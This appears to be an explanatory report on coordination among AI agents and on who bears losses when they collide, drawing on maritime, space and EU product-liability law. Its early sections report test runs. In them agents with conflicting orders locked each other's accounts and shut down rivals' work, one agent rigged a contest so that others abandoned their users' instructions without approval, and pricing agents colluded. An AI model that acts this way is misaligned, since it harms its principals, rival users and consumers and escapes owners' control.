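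*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to larger populations, using simulations and a mathematical model. In groups of DeepSeek agents, a committed 3% could replace one particular word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. Some changes were impossible for a minority of any size to make directly, but an attacker could sometimes make them by first moving the group to an intermediate word that was easier to introduce. Fewer than 10% of two-step routes needed a smaller total commitment than the direct change.

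The words in these games are arbitrary, and no owner loses money if the group switches words. A real convention might decide, for example, whose bids an auction agent answers first. A company could try to change such a convention by running many agents that all insist on a new one, much as a program gains bandwidth by opening more connections. Counting owners instead of agents would make this harder, but it would require identities that a company can't create at will.

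### Agents with contradictory orders

In one of Anthropic's August 2026 tests, the agents' instructions conflicted. Three copies of a model worked on the same machine, and each had to translate the same program into a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work.

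Across 120 runs per model, outcomes depended heavily on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts ended by force or went unresolved. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, usually after the agents worked out that they had been given conflicting orders.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest, and the losers gave way. One agent had steered the others towards tests on which its own language would probably be fastest. The losers abandoned their users' instructions under a deal that no user had approved. A truce was much better than sabotage, but an agent that acts for a person or company needs to know how much it is allowed to concede.

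In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for the company's employees. Each participant told Claude what to sell, at what price, and how to negotiate. The agents then traded in four parallel markets, of which two used only the stronger Opus model and two mixed Opus with the weaker Haiku. According to *Guardrails Between Agents*, agents for 69 employees closed 186 deals in a week. People with stronger agents got better results, and those with weaker agents didn't notice. So even when agents coordinate smoothly, the terms may favour whoever can afford the better model. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that if agents for well-resourced users keep taking scarce appointments, a platform could cap each user's share or introduce priority queues.

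### Enforcing rules between organisations

A cap or a queue needs somebody to enforce it. *Guardrails Between Agents*, published by Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin on 30 November 2026, reports 79 runs of a simulated town with ten agents, all using a Grok model. The agents could work, talk and vote, but they could also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. The paper compares *prevention*, in which the system blocks forbidden actions, with *deterrence*, in which agents report offences and the system punishes the offenders.

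Prevention stopped every forbidden action, which was guaranteed if the software worked. Deterrence was much less effective. When agents could report offences from anywhere, a signed record of all actions proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses. Yet the typical offender offended again within one simulated hour of being punished.

The researchers conclude that sanctions didn't change the punished agent's behaviour. But by their own rough figures, agents probably still gained more from offending than they lost. An act of intimidation gained an agent 80 points of influence, and a proven report lost it 210. Only a third of offences were reported, so the expected penalty was about 69 points even if every report was proven. Agents would have had to report at least 38% of offences for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. An agent that weighed the risks perfectly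 might therefore have kept offending too. One agent, instructed to create conflict, also committed 86% of the offences in these runs, so the runs mainly test how that agent responds to punishment.

The final set of runs divided the agents among three organisations to test who should run the system. When one organisation hosted it honestly, the agents committed no offences. When the host cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 offences, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 false accusations it had made against the others. With a shared record that each organisation checked for itself, the same cheating had no effect.

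This is a good argument against letting one competitor referee the rest. But under the shared record, an action needed approval from every organisation except the agent's own. A hostile organisation could therefore block its rivals by refusing to approve legitimate actions. The simulated cheat never tried this, and the agents couldn't attack the record itself. The researchers also designed the protocol they were testing, though they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

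### Written rules or learned norms

A written rule takes effect at once, and other companies can read it. In the fork experiment, a one-paragraph instruction about odd and even numbers did as well as three rounds of discussion. Learned norms take time to form, differ between models and can change if enough agents push for something else. But they can cover situations that nobody foresaw.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, treat written rules as stored results of earlier bargains. Bargaining afresh may produce a fairer or more efficient outcome, but it costs time and computing. They propose that an agent choose whichever method gives the highest expected value of

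(gain to A × gain to B) − cost of the method

Suppose two agents share a server, and each option is scored by multiplying the agents' gains and subtracting the cost. A first-come rule gives each agent a gain of 2 at almost no cost, so it scores about 4. Negotiation would raise one agent's gain to 3 but has a cost of 3, so it scores 2 × 3 − 3 = 3, and the agents should follow the rule. If the gains were ten times as large and the cost the same, the rule would score about 400 and negotiation 20 × 30 − 3 = 597, so the agents should negotiate.

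Agents with rival owners may exaggerate their gains and disagree about whether an encounter is important enough to negotiate. It seems best to write down the basics, such as who goes first, how ties are broken and what happens if nobody answers, and let agents negotiate the rest. This resembles the arrangement suggested for ships, which can settle details by message but can't easily reverse their roles. Robots.txt shows that each company still needs a reason to obey a written rule.

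### When coordination becomes collusion

Agents that are good at avoiding conflict may also avoid competing. In a pricing game run by Anthropic, three to eight agents sold the same product. Each had a wholesale cost of 10 and was told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they read the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

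Fast pricing software makes it easier for rival sellers to keep prices high. Suppose three sellers charge £15, make £5 on each sale and split 300 customers a day equally, so each earns £500 a day. If one cuts its price to £14.99, it wins all the customers and earns £1,497 a day until the others respond. If they take a day, it gains an extra £997. If their software matches the new price within a minute, it gains only about 70p and then earns slightly less than before. Each seller can work this out alone, so the price can stay at £15 without any agreement or messages between them.

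Companies can make explicit collusion harder by limiting their agents' messages to what coordination requires. For example, two delivery agents that share a loading bay need to exchange arrival times, and a message with fixed fields for the bay and the time leaves little room to discuss prices, unlike free text. But restricting messages doesn't help when agents can collude just by reading a public price list, and hiding the list would also stop customers from comparing prices.

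Using different models might help prevent collusion, since copies of one model tend to reason alike. However, the German petrol stations' margins rose without any language models. A regulator would do better to watch prices and margins than to rely on the agents' messages, because in Anthropic's game without a private channel there were no messages to read.

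## Who pays when coordination fails

When agents fail to coordinate and cause damage, the law must determine which owner bears the loss. How it allocates losses also affects what companies do beforehand, since a company that expects to pay for collisions has a reason to test how its software interacts with its rivals'. Courts have the most experience allocating such losses in cases of collisions at sea.

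### Dividing the loss at sea

Suppose ships A and B collide. A's owner loses $10 million and B's owner loses $4 million, and a court decides that A was 30% at fault and B 70%. B's owner owes 70% of A's loss, or $7 million. A's owner owes 30% of B's loss, or $1.2 million, so B's owner pays A's owner the difference of $5.8 million. A's owner ends up bearing 30% of the combined $14 million loss, and B's owner bears 70%.

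Most maritime countries divide losses this way under the 1910 Collision Convention (formally the *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law*), which also covers cases where a court can't assign percentages. How much B's owner pays depends heavily on the court's finding.

| Finding | B's owner pays A's owner |
|---|---|
| A 30% at fault, B 70% | $5.8 million |
| B alone at fault | $10 million |
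| Both at fault, in degrees the court can't establish | $3 million |
| An accident, or a cause left in doubt | Nothing |

The United States kept an older rule until 1975. If both ships were at fault, however unequally, each owner bore half of the combined loss. Most commentators trace the idea to the Laws of Oléron, a sea code of about 1150. Under that code, if a moving ship hit an anchored one, the owners shared the damage equally, provided the moving ship's crew swore that it was an accident.

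The American rule of splitting damages equally ended with the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reliable Transfer Co., Inc.* (1975), a case about a tanker that ran onto a sandbar outside New York Harbor. The Coast Guard had failed to keep a breakwater light working, and the tanker's captain had turned in a gale without checking where he was. The trial court put 25% of the fault on the Coast Guard and 75% on the tanker, but the rule still made each side pay for half the damage. The justices unanimously decided that damages should be divided by degree of fault. They kept the equal split only for cases where the faults are equal or nobody can fairly measure them.

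The U.S. Supreme Court also argued that dividing losses by fault would encourage more care than dividing them equally. Under equal division, B's owner would pay $3 million whether B deserved 10% of the blame or 90%. Under division by fault, each extra percentage point would cost B's owner $140,000. The reasoning is sound, but the Court cited no evidence that crews had become more careful in countries that already divided losses by fault.

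### When breaking a rule counts as fault

Courts measure a ship's conduct mainly against the COLREGs, but a breach makes the owner liable only if it contributed to the loss. The *Maritime Conventions Act, 1911*, which put the 1910 Convention into British law, expressly includes this condition. American courts have been harsher since the 1874 case of the *Pennsylvania*, requiring the owner of a ship that broke a safety rule to prove that the breach could not have caused the collision. The 1910 Convention abolished such presumptions.

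A judge divided fault among three ships after a collision in the English Channel in December 2002. In thick fog, the container ship Kariba was heading west, with the faster car carrier Tricolor half a mile behind and to its right. The bulk carrier Clary was heading north, on a collision course with Kariba. Kariba's captain expected Clary to pass behind him, as Clary's officer planned to do. But about 90 seconds before the officer decided to begin his turn, Kariba's captain grew worried, turned right and hit Tricolor, which sank with its cargo. Nobody died. None of the ships had sounded a foghorn or called another by radio.

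In *Otal Investments, Ltd. v. M.V. Clary* (2007), the trial judge had at first blamed only one ship, the Kariba, for a collision. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, found that all three ships involved had broken the COLREGs and helped cause the collision. It also declined to apply the Pennsylvania rule because the 1910 Convention governed the case. The trial judge then scored each ship on how far it had departed from proper care and how much that had contributed to the collision, and averaged the two scores.

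| Ship | Departure from proper care | Contribution to the collision | Share of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kariba | 40% | 86% | 63% |
| Clary | 36% | 4% | 20% |
| Tricolor | 24% | 10% | 17% |

The Second Circuit upheld these shares on a further appeal in *Otal Investments, Ltd. v. M.V. Tricolor* (2012). But if the judge had multiplied the scores instead of averaging them, Clary's share would have been about 4%. The appeals court asked only for a general explanation of the percentages, so a company can't easily predict its share even when everyone agrees on the facts.

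Clary was liable although it touched neither ship. The 1910 Convention also covers damage that a ship causes by manoeuvring, or failing to manoeuvre, even when no ships collide. An autonomous ship that sets off a chain of evasive turns could therefore share liability for damage to the others.

Someone had also altered Clary's logbook to show clear weather and two extra men on the bridge. The alteration cannot have caused the collision, but because of it the judge raised Clary's score for departing from proper care, and each point on that score added half a point of liability. A company that edits its ship's decision log after a collision could expect similar treatment.

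### Who is at fault when software chose the turn?

Suppose ship B was autonomous and its program turned too late. The 1910 Convention places liability on the vessel at fault, and in practice its owner pays, so A's owner doesn't have to work out which person made the mistake. This holds even if the mistake was made by a pilot the law required the ship to carry. A program from an outside supplier is similar to such a pilot, except that B's owner chose it.

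A's owner still has to prove fault. Suppose B's owner bought an approved program, the developer tested it well and the master supervised it properly, but the program had an error that nobody could reasonably have found. If fault means human carelessness, there was none, and A's owner bears the whole $10 million. If fault means that the ship moved in a way no careful navigator would have chosen, B was at fault.

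The international law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2020) knew of no case on a collision with an autonomous ship. It expected the human standard to apply until there was clear guidance to the contrary. That standard favours judging the ship by its movements, which also seems fairer because A's owner had no say in B's software.

After paying, B's owner may try to recover the money from someone else:

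- The master is responsible for the ship under the MASS Code, but rarely has millions of dollars, and employers usually pay for their employees' mistakes.
- If a separate company runs the remote operations centre, its contract with the owner will probably decide how much it has to contribute.
- The developer may be liable if faulty programming or faulty machine learning helped cause the collision. The owner would have to prove this, probably with evidence that the developer holds, and the software licence may limit the claim.

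How a court classifies the error also affects the owners of B's cargo. Norton Rose Fulbright asks whether faulty software would be comparable to unseaworthiness. Under the cargo rules that most trading countries use, a carrier is not liable for its crew's navigational errors, but is liable if it carelessly sends out an unseaworthy ship. The cargo owners' claim against the carrier could therefore depend on whether the court treats the program as a navigator or as equipment.

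American law also lets an owner limit its liability to the value of the ship and its freight earnings, unless it knew or should have known about the negligence. An owner that hired a competent captain can usually say it knew nothing of his mistakes at sea. It would have more difficulty saying so if its own managers had chosen the trigger time and safety zone for the whole fleet.

Friedman points out that the law of the sea treaty defines pollution as an act by humans, so a spill caused by software alone might not count. But the definition includes substances that people introduce indirectly, and a court would probably trace the spill to whoever put the ship to sea.

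### Fault without a standard in orbit

Governments, rather than owners, are liable for damage caused by satellites. The *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) applies to any state that launches a satellite, pays for its launch or provides the launch site. If the satellite causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state's liability is absolute, so the victim's government doesn't have to prove fault. If it damages another state's satellite in space, the launching state is liable only if it or people for whom it is responsible were at fault.

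The encyclopedia article *Outer Space Liability for Damages* notes that the earlier Outer Space Treaty does not explicitly require fault. The Liability Convention added a fault requirement for collisions in space but did not define fault. A judge can compare a ship's conduct with the COLREGs, but no binding international rule determines which satellite should move, at what probability of collision, or with how much notice.

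When two satellites collide and the degree of fault is unclear, the Liability Convention splits compensation equally between their states only if the collision damages a third state. Claims go through diplomatic channels. If the governments haven't settled after a year, either can ask for a three-member commission, but its award is binding only if both have agreed to be bound.

On 10 February 2009, a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, collided with a dead Russian military satellite, Cosmos 2251, about 790 kilometres above Siberia. The collision left roughly 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Neither government publicly claimed compensation from the other.

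Iridium and Russia could each have blamed the other for the collision between their satellites. Only Iridium's satellite could have moved, but Russia had left a dead satellite in a busy orbit. No binding rule required Iridium to avoid the collision or Russia to remove its satellite. Russia had also launched Iridium 33, so it was arguably a launching state of both satellites, which would have complicated an American claim against it.

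Even now, it is hard to say what a careful operator would have done. A public forecast had the satellites passing 584 metres apart. With a combined radius of 5 metres, the formula for a close approach gives a collision probability of at most 1 in 37,000 at that distance, whatever the size of the tracking error. An operator using the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 would not have manoeuvred, but one using SpaceX's present threshold of 3 in 10 million would have done so if the error was 200 metres. A commission would have had to choose a standard after the event.

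Iridium lost a working satellite, and Russia lost one it had stopped using years before. When nobody can prove fault, the owner of the more valuable satellite bears most of the loss, so it has the most reason to dodge. The owner of a dead satellite has no financial reason to remove it. If the new satellite that passed close to Starlink-6079 in December 2025 had hit it, the states involved would have faced the same uncertainty about whether failing to share a flight path counts as fault.

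### Contracts and negligence between software agents

When software agents clash, the loss is usually money or data. A program is not a legal person, so it can't owe a debt. Courts generally treat its agreements as its owner's, at least if the owner set it up to make that kind of agreement.

Singapore's Court of Appeal applied the law of mistake to trades between programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault cut off a cryptocurrency exchange's price data, its software closed some customers' positions by buying from a trading firm's program at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake. The court looked at what the firm's programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program, found no plan to exploit such a mistake, and held that the exchange had broken its contract. An owner can therefore be bound by a price its software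 accepted in circumstances nobody had imagined.

Contracts can also put the loss on the user. On 13 October 2026 the bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

Often the two owners have no contract with each other. If one company's agent overwrites a file that another company's agent was editing, the second company would normally have to sue for negligence. It would have to prove that the first owed it a duty of care, broke that duty and caused the loss. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers. Shared files also have no equivalent of the COLREGs. Nobody would go to court over a loss as small as a missed dentist's appointment.

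### Software as a product from 9 December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will soon make it easier to claim for harm caused by defective software. It counts software as a product, and a person harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

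The Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, a day earlier than in the original text, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed. Member states have to put the rules into national law by the same date. According to a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, and twelve others had drafts. If a state is late, people may have to wait, because a directive doesn't normally give one private party a claim against another until national law does.

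Suppose two rival companies' new delivery drones collide above a garden, and the wreckage injures a resident and breaks her greenhouse. She has to show that at least one drone was defective, meaning less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect. If a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court requires, the court presumes its drone was defective. While a manufacturer controls its drone's software, it is also liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply necessary safety updates. If both drones were defective, she can claim the full amount from either manufacturer. If only one was, she can still claim the full amount from its manufacturer, even if the other drone helped cause the collision.

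The companies gain much less from the Directive. It covers only damage suffered by natural persons and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so neither company can use it to recover the value of its drone. It also excludes purely financial losses. The owners of ships A and B would still have to rely on the 1910 Convention.

It is unclear whether incompatibility with a rival's software counts as a defect. Courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can expect to use with the product, including by connecting them. This plainly covers an app that connects to a drone's controls. A rival's drone coming the other way is a harder case because nobody is using the two drones together, but a court could still decide that people are entitled to expect drones to avoid each other.

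The European Commission proposed separate rules for fault-based AI claims in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want a new law, while a leading centre-right member thinks the existing AI Act is enough. One of the Greens wants the new law to cover testing and development. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, explains that recent incidents have made this issue more pressing because AI agents can cause harm before they go on sale.

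In the United States, senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Fault is easier to judge in their main example, an AI agent that carries out a cyberattack, than in a collision between two agents that both behaved as they should.

### Two reasonable programs that still collide

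Suppose ships A and B are both autonomous, and each runs a program that its own flag state has approved. Both ships slow down, each at a time its designers reasonably chose, and they collide before either program can recover. Suppose also that experts agree each program would have been safe if the other ship had kept its speed.

The cause is clear, but if neither ship was at fault, the 1910 Convention treats the collision as an accident and each owner bears its own loss. A court might avoid this result by looking harder for fault. It could settle a disputed reading of the COLREGs after the collision, as the Supreme Court did for Ever Smart and Alexandra 1. It could also decide that both companies should have tested their programs against others, or that each program should have done more in the last few minutes. Blameless collisions are therefore likely to be rarer at sea than between cars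 or satellites, which have much less time to recover.

Lawmakers have sometimes divided the loss instead of leaving it where it falls. In a report on the 1910 Convention, the Belgian Chamber of Representatives noted that when the cause was in doubt, some national laws had split the loss equally and others had divided it according to the ships' values. Strict liability could make each owner pay for the other's damage. The table assumes that A was worth twice as much as B.

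| Rule | A's owner bears | B's owner bears |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own loss | $10 million | $4 million |
| Equal split | $7 million | $7 million |
| Split by value | $9.3 million | $4.7 million |
| Each pays for the other's damage | $4 million | $10 million |

Each row adds up to $14 million. To see whether any of these rules would prevent the next collision, suppose two similar fleets have mismatched programs, and the mismatch has a 1% chance of causing such a collision each year. The expected loss is $140,000 a year. Either company could end the mismatch by adopting the other's timing, at a cost to itself of $100,000 a year in slower voyages and software work.

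The change would save the two companies $40,000 overall. But neither knows whose ship will suffer the greater damage, so each expects to bear about $70,000 a year under any of the four rules. Neither will spend $100,000 to save $70,000. They could agree to share the cost, but that would be harder with fifty companies than with two.

A well-known test in negligence law comes from a 1947 decision about a barge that broke loose. The American judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Here the precaution costs $100,000 and the expected loss is $140,000, so both companies fail the test. But if both had taken the precaution, each would have adopted the other's timing, and their programs would still have been incompatible.

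The companies need a published rule that identifies which of them should change. If a regulator published one timing and made any company that departed from it bear the whole loss, that company would expect to pay $140,000 a year and would do better to spend the $100,000. Many courts already apply a similar rule on the road by presuming that the rear driver is at fault in a rear-end collision. This gives the maker of the rear car a reason to allow for harder braking by the car in front.

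### What each liability rule encourages

| | Adopting a common rule | Sharing data | Keeping logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Strong incentive if a published rule exists | Mixed, since data can become evidence | Strong for careful companies |
| Strict liability | Weak between two agents | Fairly strong | Weak |
| Shared-fault default | Strong if departures cost more | Strong if silence costs more | Strong if missing logs cost more |
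| Compulsory insurance | Depends on the premium | Depends on the insurer's terms | Strong if the insurer demands them |

Under *negligence*, a company that follows a recognised rule has a good defence, and a careful company wants full logs to support it. Sharing information with other companies is riskier, because a warning or planned route that may prevent a collision may also help the other side's lawyers if one happens. The most serious weakness of negligence is that courts judge each company's care separately and after the event. Two companies can both be found careful even if their programs don't work together, and then neither has to pay the other for the mismatch.

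*Strict liability*, which doesn't depend on fault, suits bystanders such as the resident whose greenhouse the drones broke, who had no software to make compatible with theirs and no way to protect herself. It also makes it safer for companies to share data, since evidence of a mistake can't increase their liability. They need fewer logs to defend themselves, although they may keep them to learn from accidents. But when two agents damage each other, strict liability treats their owners alike. A company that followed the common rule would pay as much as one that ignored it, and an owner who knew that the other side would pay for its damage would have less reason to protect its own ship.

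A *shared-fault default* fixes the shares in advance. For example, each owner could pay half the damage by default, and an owner who broke the published rule, failed to announce its manoeuvre or couldn't produce its log would pay more. This targets the mismatch directly, but *Reliable Transfer* is a strong argument against it. Fixed shares can make a slightly careless owner pay for damage caused mostly by a grossly careless one, and the Pennsylvania rule made this worse by punishing small breaches that may have had little to do with the collision. An equal split would also make the owner of a cheap drone pay half the damage to an expensive one.

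Much of this objection disappears if the default applies only when a court can't otherwise establish who was at fault, and if an owner can use its log to justify departing from the rules in an emergency. The justices also rejected the argument that an equal split makes cases easier to settle, because they didn't think faster settlements justified unfair results. That argument is stronger for small clashes between software agents, where a trial would cost more than the loss. This limited default seems the most promising of the four for collisions between agents, with strict liability when bystanders are injured.

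*Compulsory insurance* has to be combined with one of the other rules, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. Its main benefit is making sure there is money to pay claims. Rares proposes in *The Collision Convention 1910* that third parties be able to sue the insurers of a wrecked or badly damaged ship directly, up to the amount at which its owner could have limited liability. Insurers can also require logs in a common format and charge lower premiums to companies that follow a common rule.

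In the two-fleet example, an insurer that covers only one company saves about $70,000 a year if that company changes its software, so it can't afford a discount that would cover the $100,000 cost. An insurer that covers both companies saves $140,000, so it can afford the discount. Shipowners' mutual insurers already pool their largest claims, which gives them some of the same interest in preventing a mismatch.

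However, insurance also weakens a company's incentive to avoid collisions, and insurers can correct for this only if they can tell a risky program from a safe one. They usually do that from past claims, but autonomous ships from different companies will seldom meet in the next few years, so there will be few claims. Until there are more, insurers may charge every program the same premium, which would give neither company a reason to change its timing.
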